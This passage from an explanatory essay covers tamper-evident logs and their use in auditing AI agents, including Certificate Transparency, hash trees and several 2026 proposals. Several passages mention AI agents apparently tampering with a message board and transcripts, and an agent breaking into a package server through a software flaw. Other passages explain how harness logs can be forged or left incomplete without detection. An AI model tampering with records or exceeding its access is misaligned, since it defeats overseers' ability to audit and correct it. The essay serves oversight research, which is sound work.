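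Their method assumes that the machine is honest when the log begins. A company that secretly kept the first key could later rewrite everything, so the method protects a company against intruders better than it protects outsiders against the company. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), assumed instead that nobody should trust the log's owner at any point, which suits self-kept records better. The owner signs and publishes a new fingerprint of the log after every entry. Outside auditors can then demand proof that a particular entry is still there, or that today's log contains all of yesterday's.

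Such proofs are very long with a plain chain, so Crosby and Wallach arranged the fingerprints in a tree. The software hashes the entries, then hashes the fingerprints together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint remains at the top. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the owner supplies the entry and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level, and the auditor recomputes the top one. This takes three neighbours for a log of eight entries and about 27 for a log of 80 million. Their prototype produced a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million entries, where a chain might have needed 800 megabytes. Anthropic could prove that any one of the 481 million transcripts it searched was unchanged by supplying about 29 fingerprints, provided it had published the top one beforehand.

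They also warned that "tamper-evidence requires auditing". If the log's owner knows that nobody will check a fingerprint, the owner can alter the entries it covers without being caught.

Certificate Transparency applies these ideas to the whole web. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from a certification authority. In 2011 hackers used the keys of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to issue hundreds of false certificates. The response was a set of public logs. Anyone can add a certificate to them, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a tree essentially the same as Crosby and Wallach's. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp. Many browsers reject a certificate that lacks timestamps from at least two logs, and website owners can watch the logs for certificates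 they never requested.

Hashing can't reveal a certificate that an authority never logged, but browsers refuse unlogged certificates, so authorities have a strong reason to log them all. A log of an AI agent's actions would be similarly complete if other systems refused any action that was not in it.

A dishonest log operator could still show different versions of the log to different people. transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* describes the remedy, in which outside organisations, called witnesses, compare the fingerprints they have received. They check that everyone has the same version and that entries have only been added to the log.

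These logs help only if someone acts on what they contain. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes twelve certificates that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it issued them for internal tests. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare missed them, even though it runs such logs itself and alerts customers to suspicious certificates. Its system did not raise alerts for numerical addresses, and it had too many certificates to review by hand. Staff misjudged two private reports before a third, on a public mailing list, reached the right team. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

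### Tests with AI agents

Several groups proposed tamper-evident logs for AI agents in 2026. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured the overhead of one in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Their software links the records of an agent's actions in a chain, combines every hundred into a tree of digital fingerprints, and posts the top fingerprint to a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. Recording an action took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for an ordinary log. Posting the fingerprints for 100,000 actions would cost about $2.30 on a secondary network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Because the software posts a fingerprint only once every hundred actions, up to 100 seconds of activity can still be rewritten if an agent acts once a second.

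They then tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated actions at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed both changes to the final action because no later entry contained that action's fingerprint. Adding the tree exposed every edit and deletion, but only the copy on the blockchain could expose a conflicting version of the log.

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. They also leave out the model's chain of thought, partly because AI providers may forbid customers to log it. In the OpenAI investigation, leaving it out would have removed the best evidence of tampering.

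Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain would detect false entries. They added one to the records of aider, a harness for coding agents, and made aider write a false record in each of 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the chain's verification.

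They had much more success when software outside the harness kept a second record. This software logged every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file that changed. They fixed the rules for comparing the two records before a test on 84 runs, in which this method found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the unaltered records. AI models that read only the harness's record did considerably worse. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues' best reader spotted about half of the altered records.

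The second record also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. When a model sent several commands at once, SWE-agent, a popular harness, rejected them and saved neither the commands nor the rejection. This left gaps in 19 of 28 runs, though every record looked complete.

The tasks in these tests lasted at most seven minutes, and Dai and colleagues mostly assumed that whoever ran the system was honest. To check for a dishonest operator, they also retrieved the AI provider's copies of 708 calls to the model, and all matched the second record. A business that rents a model from another company could use the same check. It would be much less helpful for OpenAI's or Anthropic's internal tests, because there the provider and the operator are the same company.

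### Who should hold the other copy

A developer can start by recording an agent's actions somewhere the agent can't reach. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a separate component that holds the agent's credentials and signs its requests to outside services. The agent can't make these requests without the component, so the component can record all of them. It also sends the chain's current fingerprint with each request, which gives every service the agent contacts a copy, and it sends a signed signal at regular intervals so that any interruption leaves a gap. But it can record only actions that need credentials. An agent that got in through a software flaw, as OpenAI's did with the package server, might never ask it for a signature.

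This protects the log from the agent but not from the company. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades AI audits by how independent they are and gives a 0 to logs that the operator can rewrite.

Depositing fingerprints with a third party would be a cheap improvement. If OpenAI had sent a regulator an hourly fingerprint of all its stored test runs, along with the number of runs, METR's investigators could have checked when they arrived at the end of July whether anyone had changed the transcripts since the deposits. They would also have known on the first day how many runs existed, although not which ones were relevant. An hourly fingerprint of the agents' message board, stored outside OpenAI's network, could have helped settle whether agents had tampered with the board before the company copied it.

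But a fingerprint can't replace lost evidence. If an outsider had held fingerprints of the CIA's 92 interrogation tapes, they would have helped prove that the tapes had existed, which nobody disputed, but not what was on them. To preserve the contents, the outsider needs a full copy. Schneier and Kelsey pointed out that with a fast and reliable connection, the simplest method is to send every entry straight to the trusted machine. A developer could encrypt the copy so that the third party couldn't read it. The developer might still refuse to hand over the key, but it could no longer destroy the evidence. The EU's logging rules require nothing of this kind.

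The systems an agent contacts can also keep records, as Hugging Face did. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves why an auditor needs such a source. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent, and the agent's signed log supports the claim. The log would look the same if the agent had also sent one unapproved email and left it out, so no sound test of the log alone can confirm the claim.

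In Zhao's invented example, the log lists three emails and passes verification, but the mail gateway, a server that all outgoing email must pass through, has recorded four. The mismatch does not prove that the agent sent the fourth email, because a person might have used the same account. Zhao recommends naming a second party to record each important kind of action.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes making this routine. Each service that an agent contacts would write a receipt for what the agent did, encrypt it for the agent's owner, sign it and submit it to a public log. The owner could later collect the receipts and reconstruct the agent's activity. The scheme seems well suited to agents that log in normally but less suited to break-ins, because an attacker who gets around the login may also get around the software that writes receipts.

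### The comparison with flight recorders

Airliners carry flight recorders, which are built to survive a crash and continuously store instrument data. After a serious accident, independent investigators, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, take the recorder and read the data themselves. The airline doesn't choose which minutes they examine. OpenAI, by contrast, chose the transcripts and limited the dates.

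Agent Flight Recorder would not have changed this, because the operator keeps the log's contents and the keys to them, and an auditor depends on the operator to provide both. Investigators can take an aircraft's flight recorder because the law lets them, and improving the recorder would not give them that right.

The comparison is weak because an airliner's crash is obvious, so somebody always looks for the recorder, whereas Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed for more than six months. An AI developer needs somebody to read its logs even when nothing seems to have gone wrong, which is closer to what the people watching certificate logs do.

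### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Public logs work for certificates because certificates contain little that is private, though some website owners still object. DigiCert, a large certification authority, used to let customers keep certificates with sensitive names out of the logs, but since June 2026 it has logged every new public certificate. *VCT* (2026), a proposal for verifiable records of chatbot conversations, argues that outsiders can't inspect these conversations in the same way because users' messages are private.

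Most of these proposals therefore keep the contents private and give outsiders only fingerprints. *aiAuthZ* (2026) also lets a company erase the contents of old entries. The fingerprints remain, so the chain can still be verified, and the erasure is logged as a new entry. This helps a company that has to delete personal data, but the company could also use it to destroy evidence. An investigator would see when the contents were erased but not what they were. To reduce this risk, Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation needs more time. They would put redacted logs in ordinary incident reports and give investigators fuller ones. Redaction is not entirely safe, because attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from data with the names replaced, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes.

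To protect trade secrets, Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each action with its own key. An auditor who needs three actions out of a thousand can receive three keys and confirm that those entries are genuine. But if a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, every action in the batch becomes readable. The auditor also has to know which actions to ask for. If the operator chooses them, the auditor may see only harmless ones.

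Fingerprints need little storage, so storage is a stronger objection to keeping full copies. Fingerprints of all 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would take up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the second record needed to be only slightly larger than the records it checked, although the version they stored was 2.78 times as large. Public logs that anyone can search are much more expensive. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reported that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certification authority, was paying close to a million dollars a year for its logs, in which six months of certificates could fill 7 to 10 terabytes. Let's Encrypt has since moved to a cheaper design that stores the log as ordinary files instead of in a large database.
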